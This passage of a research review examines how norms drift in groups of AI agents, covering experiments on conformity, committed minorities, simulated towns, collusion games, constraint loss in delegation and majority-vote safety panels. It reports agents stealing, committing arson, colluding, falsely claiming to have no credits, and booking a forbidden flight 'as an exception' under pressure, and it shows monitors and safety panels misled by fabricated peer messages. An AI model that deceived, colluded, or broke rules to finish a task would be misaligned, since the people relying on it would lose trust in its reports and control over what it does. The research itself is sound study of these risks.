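At any moment, about 6% of the agents in a group in this trap support the favoured option, but which agents do so keeps changing because every agent answers afresh each time. A monitor that watched for long enough would see all 50 agents behaving alike. These experiments are therefore relevant to how a group's norm can stay away from its members' preference, but they include no consistent holdouts that a correction mechanism could single out.

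De Marzo and colleagues' equation for unyielding agents can also describe holdouts. In the triage example, suppose two of the twenty agents always escalate. If m is now the balance among the other eighteen, the balance in the whole group is 0.9m + 0.1, and a steady state must satisfy:

m = tanh(b(0.9m + 0.1 + h))

With b = 2 and h = 0.2, this equation has no solution in which the other agents mostly close alerts. The two holdouts are enough to bring the others back, and an engineer who retrained them to behave like the rest would create a trap. With b = 3 and the same h, the trap exists despite both holdouts. The equation treats the group as very large, so a real group of twenty would fluctuate around these results, but it suggests that removing a few holdouts can have a larger effect than one would expect from their number.

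### A triage group that recovered

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, built a group much closer to the triage example. Twelve Llama 3.1 8B agents repeatedly decided whether to escalate or dismiss the same security alert. A program paired them at random. Each agent chose before seeing its partner's choice, then stored both choices in a memory of its last five encounters. The prompt awarded 100 points for matching the partner and took away 50 for differing, so these agents were told to coordinate.

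The researchers first let the agents interact undisturbed for 15 rounds of 12 pairings and measured how often an agent dismissed the alert for each number of dismissals in its memory, from zero to five. To calculate what would happen if some agents always dismissed the alert, they then looked for a dismissal rate that would reproduce itself.

For two, four and five committed agents, the forecast dismissal rates among the other agents were 60%, 65% and 68%, and the observed rates were 61%, 66% and 68%. Magistrali and Shani had counted any forecast within five points as a success, which was an easy target because guessing 65% every time would also have met it. The same method was also accurate to within five points for groups of 24 and 48, although its forecasts under attack were about three points too high.

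To test recovery, they kept six committed agents in the group for either 5 or 30 rounds, then replaced them with fresh agents. After 30 more rounds, the average dismissal rate was 53% in both cases, close to where it had started. But only five of the eight groups in each condition ended within five points of their own starting rate.

In a smaller test, the researchers removed the committed agents without replacing them, and the six remaining agents kept their memories. All four groups recovered at first, but each later had another spell of three or more rounds in which at least three-quarters of the agents dismissed. Some groups that had never met a committed agent also had such spells, so the later spells may have been ordinary fluctuations.

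The alert in these tests was deliberately borderline, so returning to the original rate did not mean returning to a correct decision. The researchers also tried an alert that a written policy clearly forbade the agents to dismiss, and undisturbed agents dismissed it about 1% of the time. With six committed agents in the group, the others still dismissed it 1% of the time if the committed agents gave no reasons, and 5% if they argued for dismissal. The other agents therefore mostly followed a clear rule even when half the group ignored it. An instruction such as "when in doubt, escalate" gives less protection, because a drifting group can change what counts as doubt.

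Testing agents one at a time poorly predicted how they behaved in a group. Magistrali and Shani compared two alerts about a backup transfer. In one, a minor log entry was missing, and in the other, the entry had arrived late and matched the records. Agents on their own dismissed these alerts at similar rates, 39% and 34%. In a group with no committed agents, the rates were about 26% and 54%.

### Why did one group get stuck and the other recover?

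Most of the disagreement is about how steep the response curve is. Suppose the share of agents dismissing an alert rises by ten percentage points. In Magistrali and Shani's undisturbed groups, this would raise each agent's own chance of dismissing by about five points. Those five points would add two or three more, and the disturbance would die out. Their fitted curve never gets steep enough for a disturbance to sustain itself. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, a ten-point rise adds at most 10 × b points, at the steepest part of the curve. With b = 2, that is 20 points, so the disturbance can keep growing.

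However, the margin is narrow. A disturbance can sustain itself only if the steepness exceeds 1. Magistrali and Shani put the upper bound on their curve's steepness at 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.78 to 1.02.

The choice of model explains part of the difference. De Marzo and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B and found that it followed majorities less than most of the other models, so the two studies are broadly consistent on the one model they share. Magistrali and Shani also tried models from the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families but could not use them. When tested alone, these models nearly always escalated a given alert or nearly always dismissed it, but that consistency does not mean they would resist a group.

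The agents also had different information. De Marzo and colleagues showed each agent everyone else's current opinion, whereas the triage agents remembered only five encounters. Because the majority in a random sample of five can differ from the majority in the population, even an agent that always copied the majority of its five remembered partners would have a steepness of at most about 1.9. An agent that copies the majority of a complete list has no such limit. The triage agents also had a description of the evidence to consider, while De Marzo and colleagues' agents had only two short phrases.

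Temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, probably matters less. It was 0.7 for the triage agents and 0.2 for the others. Magistrali and Shani calculate that at 0.5 or below, their upper bound would exceed 1 and no longer rule out a trap. But De Marzo and colleagues saw little change in their curves between 0.1 and 0.5. The instruction to coordinate can't explain the recovery, because it should have made the triage agents conform more.

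A designer could try to reduce conformity by giving each agent's private judgement more weight. In a two-run pilot, Magistrali and Shani averaged each agent's usual decision with the one it would have made without memory of its peers. This reduced the effect of the committed agents by only 1.6 percentage points.

### Does it help if agents can see each other's reasons?

Showing reasons might help, since a holdout could explain why an alert looks doubtful. Magistrali and Shani tested this by letting agents read a one-sentence reason for each remembered choice. Three of the twelve agents always dismissed alerts and gave an expert-sounding argument for doing so. When the other nine agents' reasons were hidden, this pressure raised the nine's dismissal rate from 26% to 47%. When their reasons were visible, the rate was 43% without the pressure and 41% with it.

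Visible reasons had blocked the committed agents' influence, but the group was already dismissing far more alerts before those agents arrived. So the researchers ran a more careful comparison on the other backup alert. They let each group settle, copied it, and continued one copy with six committed agents and the other without. In another condition, they replaced the reasons with random words to check whether the extra text alone made a difference.

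| What agents saw in place of their ordinary peers' reasons | Dismissals without committed agents | Dismissals with six committed agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9% | 69.9% | +14.0 points |
| Genuine reasons | 62.0% | 64.8% | +2.8 points |
| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | +14.0 points |

Genuine reasons again reduced the committed agents' influence, and groups with genuine reasons again dismissed more to begin with. Under pressure, all six of these groups reached the point where at least three-quarters of the ordinary agents dismissed for three rounds in a row, taking about 17 rounds on average. Only one of the six groups with random words reached it within 60 rounds. Even without committed agents, five of the six groups with genuine reasons reached it.

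The column without committed agents matters most for norm drift, because drift has no attacker. Agents that read each other's reasons for closing alerts may persuade each other to close more of them. The size of this effect is uncertain, because in an earlier batch of runs on the same alert, groups with visible reasons dismissed it only 41–52% of the time, even under pressure. Some of the reasons in the earlier experiments were also of doubtful value, since in about a quarter of decisions the agent either wrote its reason afterwards to fit the choice or gave none.

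### Conventions that nobody preferred

A group can develop a preference that none of its members started with. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. Randomly paired agents each picked a letter, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points otherwise. They remembered their last five games, and the prompt did not tell them they belonged to a group. Most groups agreed on a single letter within 15 rounds.

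When the only choices were Q and M, agents with an empty memory picked each about half the time, yet groups settled on one letter more often than the other. For Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers traced this to how agents handled mixed experience. An agent almost always kept its letter after a successful match and switched after a failure, whichever letter it had played. After two failed games, however, agents favored M. Those that had played M and then Q chose M again 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. By the third game, M led 56% to 44%, and later games reinforced that lead.

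Established conventions were not always stable. The share of committed agents needed to overturn one ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter the group had settled on. Llama 3.1 70B groups that started with everyone using the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any committed agents. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a settled group changing its convention without outside pressure. However, choosing Q or M has no consequences in itself, and the prompt rewarded matching.

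### Group size

A small trial can miss the problem. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) ran the naming game with pairs of words that have social meaning, such as "her" and "his". They recorded how each of four models responded to every possible memory, then used those records to simulate groups far too large to run directly. The largest had a million agents, according to Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London.

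Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference the agents already had, or create one where they had none. For example, individual Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For "her" and "his", all four models started from almost the same position, but groups converged on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two.

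Chance mattered less as groups grew, and above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another. A company that tested five agents and then deployed five hundred could therefore see a different norm emerge from the same model and instructions. Flint and colleagues stress that this kind of misalignment is a mismatch between individual and group preferences within the game, not a departure from human values.

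### Does it matter who is in the majority?

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, used some newer models and allowed more than two answers by having all the agents rate their attitudes on seven-point scales. They simulated 104 people with different personalities and instructed five of them to hold extreme views on an election and never change them. With GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, the ordinary agents moved 2.7 to 2.8 points towards the extremists and had roughly stopped changing by the second round, when the simulation ended.

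Ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents moved almost as far in the first round, by 2.5 points, but their shift shrank to 1.0 point in the second round and 0.7 by the fifth. It shrank while the extremists were still there, whereas Magistrali and Shani's groups recovered only after the committed agents had gone.

It is hard to say how much of the movement was due to the extremists, because Chen and colleagues compared the final attitudes with a single survey taken before any interaction and did not run the same opinion simulation without extremists. In a similar simulation of a financial crisis, one extremist in 104 agents had about as much effect as ten. This could mean that one extremist is enough to move the agents, or that the alarming scenario would have moved them without any.

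How often a model conforms depends on how its peers are labelled as well as how many there are. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave twelve models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no labels, 16.7% when the peers were labelled as members of the model's own group, and 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another group. The groups could be AIs and humans, different model families, or simply "blue" and "green".

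One ally made Asch's students much less likely to conform, but it did not help these models in the same way. When a model faced a wrong majority from its own group, adding a correct peer from that group barely changed its conformity. Adding a correct peer from the other group raised conformity to 21.4%. A holdout that runs on a different company's model might therefore make the rest of the group more likely to keep its wrong answer.

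Soffer and colleagues also found that describing the wrong majority as "safety-aligned" raised conformity to 19.6%. The drift might speed up if the triage agents could see the monitor label the eighteen as compliant and the two as anomalous.

Asking the models to reason step by step roughly halved conformity to unlabelled peers, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effects of group labels. De Marzo and colleagues had switched off or minimised reasoning in several of their models, so agents that reason may fall into fewer traps than their figures suggest. This is less certain for political opinions, which have no correct answer to reason towards. The difference between opinions and questions with correct answers may also help explain conflicting findings about model size. Soffer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger models gave in to wrong majorities less often, while De Marzo and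 colleagues found that larger models tended to follow majority opinion more.

### From a sudden majority to gradual drift

Most of these experiments introduced a contrary majority or a committed minority all at once. They also mostly made agents choose between two options, which left no room for small changes, such as an agent closing slightly more alerts than it did the week before. Simulations that run for days or weeks test gradual drift more directly.

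De Marzo and colleagues' formula suggests how a gradual cause could lead to a lasting change, although they did not test this. Suppose the triage agents have b = 2 and start with a bias of h = 0.2 towards escalating. Over several quiet weeks, as the team's notes fill up with harmless alerts, the bias weakens and then turns towards closing. Even when h has fallen almost to −0.27, about 85% of the agents' decisions are still to escalate. Just beyond that point, the group switches to closing nearly every alert.

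If the alerts then become more dangerous and h returns to 0.2, the group stays at about 94% closing until h rises above 0.27. Its members would again favour escalation if the group were evenly split, but they now see most of the group closing alerts. With b below 1, there is no tipping point, and the group's behaviour would follow its members' bias as it fell and rose again.

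## Do AI agent populations drift when they run for days or weeks?

Groups of AI agents have ended up behaving very differently after days of running together. But the long-running studies published so far show no clear case of well-behaved agents gradually settling on a laxer standard. In the longest controlled experiment, most agents kept the habits of their underlying model. Shorter experiments have isolated several processes that could change a norm without anyone trying to change it.

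### Fifteen days in five towns

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) left ten agents to run a simulated town for fifteen days. They set up five copies of the town with the same roles, rules and starting resources. Four of the towns each used one model for all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents.

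The agents had more than 120 tools, a permanent memory, and access to real news and weather. They needed energy, which cost credits, and an agent that ran out of energy died. Every few days they presented their achievements and voted on who deserved new credits.

The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, but the tools let agents punch each other, steal credits and burn buildings. The instructions partly contradicted themselves, listing punching as a way to gain influence and then calling physical violence criminal.

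Agents could also change the rules by vote. A proposal passed with the support of at least 70% of all agents, or seven out of ten, including the proposer. Proposals could amend the town's constitution, redistribute credits, sanction an agent or remove it permanently. Seven drifted agents could therefore have expelled a holdout without breaking the rules. Any four agents could have blocked a proposal by withholding their support.

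The towns diverged within the first week. The Claude agents all survived, committed no crimes and added 32 articles to their constitution, with 98% of votes in favour. The Grok agents were fighting within hours, and all died within four days. The Gemini agents all survived but committed crimes throughout. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules and never voted on anything, and all of them died. In the mixed town, three of the ten agents survived.

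### What changed when the models lived together

The table gives violations as a share of all actions.

| Model | In a town of its own | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Grok's rate fell by about 90%. Akkil and colleagues think the more restrained agents around the Grok agents held them back. If so, peers can improve an agent's behaviour as well as corrupt it. But the Grok agents may not have adopted any new standard, and their neighbours may have kept conflicts from escalating by not hitting back. In the Grok town, one agent's punch was immediately returned, and threats and a theft followed within 75 minutes. The sample is also small, and one of the three Grok agents committed nine of their ten violations.

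The two Claude agents barely drifted. They committed three violations in 8,168 actions, and Kade committed all three on the tenth day. A Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole credits from it twice. The researchers call this "normative drift", but retaliation against an arsonist is weak evidence that Kade had come to regard theft as acceptable.

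Agents running on the same model also sometimes behaved very differently. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations. The third Gemini agent committed only three, even though its role description as "conflict mediator" encouraged physical confrontation.

These figures come from one representative run of each town. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and saw the same broad outcomes, but the numbers varied, and the researchers make no statistical claims about the models. They also used cheaper models instead of each company's best.

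### Did standards slip over time?

A difference between towns doesn't show that any of them drifted. Agents that break rules at a constant rate from the first day have not drifted, however high that rate is. The total number of crimes in the Gemini town rose in almost a straight line, which looks more like a constant tendency to break rules than a gradual decline in standards.

Another count from the same town looks more like drift. Akkil and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify all 70,489 logged actions from the five towns. It flagged about 37 actions a day in the Gemini town over the first eight days of the log and about 80 a day over the last nine. However, the researchers did not check most of these flags, which include failed attempts and diary entries that only mention a crime.

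The mixed town's crimes rose quickly and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that the behaviour may have reached saturation or that the population may have developed some restraint. The deaths of seven of the town's ten agents could also explain the levelling off.

The most interesting change happened in the Claude town, where the classifier flagged no deceptive statements in the first nine days and 29 over the next eight. In 18 of them, agents told others that they had no credits left and would soon shut down, although the town's ledger showed that they still had credits. The other 11 were part of experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how others would react. This is the closest example in the study of a well-behaved group becoming laxer, and counting crimes alone would have missed it. But the 29 flags came from only about six episodes, because one false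 claim sent to five agents counted five times. The researchers did not test whether the agents had copied each other or started bluffing independently.

In the mixed town, by contrast, the ledger and other records confirmed no deception by the Claude agents.

### A monitor that flagged truthful reports

The classifier also flagged some agents for deception when they had truthfully reported thefts and arson, a mistake that matters for holdouts. In one case, a Gemini agent complained that another agent had stolen five credits and set a building on fire. The classifier treated the complaint as a fabrication, but the ledger and the fire log showed that it was true.

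Akkil and colleagues checked every deception flag against such records:

| Town | Confirmed | Not deception | Impossible to check | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini | 5 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Mixed | 12 | 7 | 9 | 28 |
| Claude | 18, plus 11 in declared experiments | 0 | 0 | 29 |

The false alarms included open offers to buy votes as well as truthful accusations. The classifier received only 50 actions at a time, with at most 300 characters of detail about each, so it often lacked the evidence that would have supported an accusation. A monitor without a record of the original offence may flag the complaint instead. This can happen even if the group has not drifted and the monitor does not use the group's consensus as its reference. But when a group commits more offences, its honest members have more to report, and such a monitor has more chances to flag their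 reports.

The researchers ran the classifier afterwards, so nothing happened to the agents it flagged. The paper and its appendices report no vote to sanction or remove an agent that had broken few rules. The closest measure is an "inaction tax" that the Claude agents adopted on their first day. It took credits from agents they considered stagnant, so it penalised low output rather than rule-keeping.

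The absence of such votes is only modestly reassuring. The Claude town had no crimes for a holdout to object to, the Grok agents died too soon to develop much of a government, and the GPT-5-mini agents never voted. In the mixed town, support for proposals stayed around 55%, so it would have been hard to get seven votes for any proposal.

### Two million agents and no common direction

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote on each other's posts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examined the network when it had more than two million registered agents and found almost no signs that its members were becoming more alike.

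The researchers converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For every agent with at least ten posts, they averaged these numbers separately for the first and second halves of its posts, then measured the change between the two averages. Most changes were modest. They compared the direction of each agent's change with the average direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The results clustered around 0. Agents were as likely to move away from the network's average as towards it.

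Approval had no visible effect on what agents posted next. In each batch of an agent's posts, the researchers identified the 30% with the best scores and the 30% with the worst, and checked whether the agent's next batch moved towards the best-scoring posts. It did so no more than when they shuffled the scores at random. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more like it either.

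This is good evidence that agents don't inevitably converge once enough of them interact. It is weaker evidence about norms, because Li and colleagues measured what agents wrote about, not whether they followed rules. Two triage agents could write about different alerts while both became less willing to escalate. An average over as few as five posts is also noisy enough to hide a small common shift. Moltbook's agents have no shared job, unlike a company's agents, which work on the same queue, read the same notes and often run on the same model.

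The most detailed figures for periods of months come from a simulation, not from real agents. Rath modelled 847 workflows and projected that drift would become detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Drifting groups completed 50.6% of tasks successfully, compared with 87.3% for stable groups. They also had nearly six times as many conflicts between agents and needed human intervention more often. A group whose agents drifted together could instead become more harmonious.

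### Easy cases can teach agents to skip a check

Agents can learn the wrong lesson from their own success even without an adversary. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models maths problems that they could solve by reasoning alone or with a coding tool. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The model lost 0.2 units if it reasoned alone and 0.7 if it used the tool.

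Using the tool takes an extra 0.5 units. On a hard problem, it is worth using if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points (0.5/5.0). On an easy problem, it would have to raise that chance by 42 percentage points, so skipping it is usually sensible. The danger is that an agent gets into the habit of skipping the tool and does so on hard problems too.

The researchers showed the models a growing record of easy problems before testing them on hard ones. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B had been rewarded during training for using the tool, but after five rounds its tool use on hard problems had fallen from 57% to 17%, and its accuracy from 59% to 45%. The original model declined less. Its tool use fell from 45% to 25%, and its accuracy from 55% to 50%.

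The triage agents are in a similar position, because most doubtful alerts turn out to be harmless and escalating each one takes time. All twenty could learn to stop escalating without influencing each other, as in the earlier example of the slow paging tool. An agent that happened to receive more of the dangerous alerts would have less reason to stop, and could look like the deviant because it had better evidence.

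Only the history in the models' prompts changed during these tests, not their parameters. Deleting that history should therefore restore the original behaviour, unless the agents have written the new habit into shared files.

### When a violation pays only if others join in

Han and colleagues also tested whether violations spread. Eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. Some versions of the model had already been trained not to. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw what the others had done.

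Let p be the chance that enough agents collude. Colluding pays on average if:

1.2p + 0.8(1 − p) > 1

This holds when p is above one-half, so each agent's best choice depends on what it expects from the others. With a threshold of four colluders, agents without the training colluded 76.8% of the time at the start, compared with 35.7% for those with the more effective training.

Suppose each of an agent's seven peers colludes 35.7% of the time, independently. If the agent joins in, its chance of success depends heavily on the threshold:

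| Colluders needed | Chance of success for an agent that joins in |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95% |
| 4 | 48% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 8 | less than 0.1% |

With a threshold of four, the trained group starts almost exactly at the tipping point, and a chance success in one round can push it past that point. In one game that Han and colleagues describe, five of the eight trained agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Agents that had been cautious cited the previous round's result when they switched to colluding. Across the experiment, collusion generally rose at thresholds of two and four and fell at six and eight, often to almost nothing.

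Early failures can therefore protect a norm that early successes could destroy. The evidence is limited, though, because the game had only seven versions with eight agents in each, and the starting rates match 43 and 20 choices out of 56. Three rounds are also far too few to show how long a new norm would last.

A bargaining experiment in the same study is closer to a holdout's situation. Eight agents negotiated a number over six rounds, some instructed to raise it and the rest to lower it. Proposing no change or a move in the wrong direction counted as a violation. Violations were more common with a seven-to-one split than with a five-to-three split, and the outnumbered agents were especially likely to give way. Training helped more in this experiment. Agents trained to stick to their role kept violations low for all six rounds, while violations rose among untrained agents.

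### Exceptions under pressure

An agent can also reason its way into breaking a rule. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave agents tasks that were difficult or impossible to complete within the rules. In one, which was worded urgently, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without booking a flight. It searched the rail routes, found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, and tried several alternatives. It then reasoned that the traveller's arrival mattered more than the rule and decided to book a flight "as an exception". When the urgent wording was removed, the agent met the same obstacle and declined the request.

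All five models tested followed fewer constraints under pressure. GPT-4o appeared to trade safety for success, as its adherence fell from 71% to 55% while its success rate rose from 61% to 69%. This was not the general pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro's adherence fell even more, from 69% to 47%, and its success rate also fell, from 66% to 59%.

Asking GPT-4o to review its plan for violations did not help, and its adherence under pressure was slightly lower, at 53%. The model may have used the extra reasoning to come up with a better excuse. Jiang and Tang scored how elaborately each model justified its violations, and the most capable models scored highest. However, GPT-4o did the scoring, including for its own answers, and all five models date from 2025 or earlier.

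These were single agents making single exceptions. A group's norm would shift only if the exception became a precedent, as accepted O-ring damage did at NASA. If agents share memory, a triage agent under time pressure might close a doubtful alert and note that the delay would have been unacceptable, and the next agent might find the note and treat it as policy. Jiang and Tang did not test whether exceptions become precedents in this way.

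### Rules that get lost in memory and delegation

An agent cannot follow a rule that it never received. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use "constraint drift" for the way a safety rule can lose its force as a task passes between agents. They list five ways this can happen. Two involve memory and delegation:

- A summary blurs the rule. An instruction not to delete anything outside one folder becomes an instruction to clean up irrelevant files.
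- A delegated task expands. Permission to inspect a system's configuration becomes permission to edit it.

A rule can disappear without any agent intending to remove it. If a rule has a 98% chance of surviving each handover, its chance of surviving fifty is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. In the triage group, "when in doubt, escalate" might become "escalate serious alerts" in a summary that new agents read when they start. Those agents would begin with the drifted standard and see no conflict with their instructions, and the agents that still had the original text would be the holdouts.

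Li, Ma and colleagues offer this mainly as an argument. They replayed 4,979 recorded runs of agents handling private data, but the replay did not measure how often rules disappear from summaries or how often delegated permissions grow. Forbidden information appeared in the final output of 27.2% of runs and in messages between agents in 68.8%. Filtering the final output reduced the first figure to 2.9% but left the second unchanged, so an overseer who reads only the final output can miss most of the breaches.

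### Would a drifted group resist correction?

As Reid and colleagues describe it, shared-understanding drift can develop simply because agents adapt to each other's words, habits and files. It doesn't require an initial error or a moment of decision, and it can happen even if each agent reasons correctly from the information it has. The drift can go unnoticed because each agent checks its work against the shared material, but nobody checks that material against anything outside the group.

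Reid and colleagues suggest regularly checking the group's working assumptions against an external source and labelling files to show whether anyone has verified them. Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. In the AI Village, agents from more than one company came to believe in an invented contact list and searched for it.

They also point out that existing conformity benchmarks measure how easily an agent switches to a wrong answer, or how long it holds out, but not whether the wrong answer persists after correction. An agent that switches easily might switch back just as easily, while one that takes weeks to change could be very hard to correct.

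Some of De Marzo and colleagues' populations kept an imposed opinion after the pressure ended, which comes closer to such a test, but nobody told those agents that they were wrong. In a fuller test, researchers would let a group drift, correct it from outside, and count the corrections needed before the original behaviour returned and stayed. In an unplanned example from the AI Village, one agent tried to rebuild the contact list from its own mailbox despite repeated correction, and the search ended only when a human stepped in.

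## Have AI groups been seen to overrule or punish members that were right?

Groups of language models have outvoted members that were right, and some small models have punished the most generous players in a game. In other experiments, mostly with more capable models, agents discounted false accusations or judged an individual by its own record instead of its group's. None of these experiments covers the whole sequence, in which a group's norm gradually shifts and the group then corrects the members that keep to the old one.

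### A safety panel that flagged every harmless item

Some developers screen content for harm by taking a majority vote among several language models, so that one model's mistake does not decide the outcome. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tests how such a panel votes when all its members first read the same misleading message.

Six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each judged whether an item was safe and then judged it again after reading a message. In the main condition, the message listed six named peers who all gave the wrong answer. In the control, six peers made no comment. The researchers wrote the peers' lines, so the models never saw each other's real votes. The six models formed a panel, which flagged an item if at least four of them called it unsafe.

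| What the models had seen | False alarms by the average model | False alarms by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| No peers | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six silent peers | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers giving the wrong answer | 87.5% | 100% |

After reading the incorrect message, the panel flagged the harmless item in all 1,483 cases. One item asked for the best way to gut a fish. All six models called it safe on their own but flagged it after reading the message. Overall, about one in eight individual votes was still correct, but the panel overruled them every time.

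False alarms also increased when peers were silent, perhaps because some models took the second request as a hint that their first answer was wrong. The message containing the wrong answer also differed from the silent-peer message in its names, wording and length, so its extra effect can't be attributed to the wrong answer alone.

### Why the vote made a shared error worse

Suppose each of the six models wrongly flags a harmless item with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least four of them do so is:

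P = 15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

The three terms cover four, five and six mistaken votes, and 15 is the number of ways to choose which four models are mistaken. The formula gives 47% when p is 0.565, the average after silent peers, so the vote removes some errors, but it gives 97% when p is 0.875, so the vote adds errors. The break-even value of p is about 0.65.

The message only had to raise each model's error rate past the break-even point, without making the models' mistakes coincide. A larger panel would not help, because above that point, adding members with the same error rate makes a wrong verdict more likely. The same arithmetic applied to the triage group. Once most of its members had drifted far enough, the group escalated less often by vote than any member did individually.

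The real panel reached 100% instead of 97% because its members differed. If five models always flag and the sixth flags a quarter of the time, the average flag rate is 87.5%, but the five win every vote. The actual panel was probably close to this. Two models already flagged nearly everything after silent peers, and three more almost always followed the message. Only Qwen2.5-32B mostly resisted, and its correct votes made no difference. Hu and Qu's calculation, which uses each model's own error rate, predicts the panel's results to within a point in both peer conditions.

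### Accusations moved the models more than reassurance

Models that had called an item safe switched 75.3% of the time when a message called it unsafe, but models that had called an item unsafe switched to safe only 16.8% of the time. The panel therefore missed only slightly more harmful items after the wrong message (7.7%) than after silent peers (6.3%).

The pooled figures exaggerate this asymmetry. Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B never switched to "safe", and they account for 44% of the cases in which a model could have switched to it. The other four models switched to "unsafe" 75% of the time and to "safe" 30% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B followed nearly every message in either direction.

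If models judged agents the way they judged this content, peers' accusations would hurt an agent more than their support would help it. Even one accuser would matter, because a single wrong peer increased reversals of correct "safe" verdicts by about 12 percentage points in the four models tested. An obviously innocent agent would not be much safer, since the models reversed 86% of their verdicts on items they had first rated as completely harmless.

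But Hu and Qu's models judged content, not agents, and in the triage example the asymmetry could help or hurt the holdouts. A panel would be easier to push towards calling an alert dangerous, which is the holdouts' answer, but also towards calling the holdouts faulty.

Some models resisted their peers' verdicts much better than others. In a smaller test of OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed every correct "safe" verdict and GPT-4.1 mini reversed 8–20%, depending on the dataset. The newer GPT-5.4 mini reversed 12–58%, so newer models don't always resist better. Asking models to think again independently restored only 44% of the shifted verdicts in Qwen2.5-7B, the only model with enough of them to measure. Keeping peers' verdicts out of the prompt would remove this source of error.

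### Can a correct minority win a debate?

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), the agents could argue with each other, unlike Hu and Qu's invented peers, who gave no arguments. Teams of three or four agents worked on logic puzzles in which each character is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies or a spy who may do either. The agents proposed solutions, debated the characters one at a time and could revise their answers after each debate. A majority vote then decided each character's role.

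Agents that began a debate in a correct majority finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time, but those that began in a wrong majority corrected themselves much less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 3.6% in one of its teams.

These are success rates for members of the majority, so they indicate how hard it would be for a holdout to persuade them. They provide little evidence about whether the holdout would give in. The results for holdouts are more encouraging, because agents kept a correct minority answer more readily than they abandoned an incorrect one. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the agent's first answer, which is useful if that answer is right.

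Debate also did much more good than harm. It raised the teams' accuracy from 17% to 69% on puzzles with four characters and from 3% to 36% on puzzles with eight. Agents rarely overturned a wrong majority, but doing so had the strongest positive association with the team's final accuracy. Teams did better when they started without a clear majority.

An agent can check an argument about a logic puzzle against the characters' statements. The triage agents have no similar way to check what counts as "doubtful", so a holdout with a good argument might persuade fewer of them.

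### When members that are right keep quiet

A group does not have to overrule a holdout that never speaks up. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* gives a formula for how much silence a team can afford. Suppose nearly everyone in a team is wrong and a few members are right. The outcome depends on three rates:

- c is how often a member that disagrees with the majority publicly states the majority's answer anyway.
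- a is how often a member that does this also adopts the majority's answer privately.
- γ (gamma) is the net rate at which open disagreement moves members to the right answer.

In each round, the number of members that are right is multiplied by:

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The minority loses members through silence and gains them through open disagreement. It grows if the gain is larger, which means that c must be below a critical value:

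c* = γ/(γ + a)

For example, suppose members always reconsider when everyone they see disagrees with them, and then settle on the right answer 80% of the time. Then γ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a is 0.5, the critical value is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55, so the minority can grow even if its members hide their view half the time. If a is zero, members keep their private view, so silence slows the recovery but prevents it only if they always hide that view.

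If a drifted agent uses the drifted standard to reconsider an alert, it may settle on the intended answer less than half the time. γ would then be negative, and the minority would shrink even if every holdout spoke openly.

The researchers tested the model with nine language models in teams of five, acting as a hiring panel. Everyone read a briefing that favoured the weaker candidate, but the members' combined private notes favoured the stronger one. Telling members to answer honestly made them withhold less and made discussion more useful, while telling them to value cohesion did the opposite. The expected pattern also appeared on two of three outside benchmarks but was unclear on the third.

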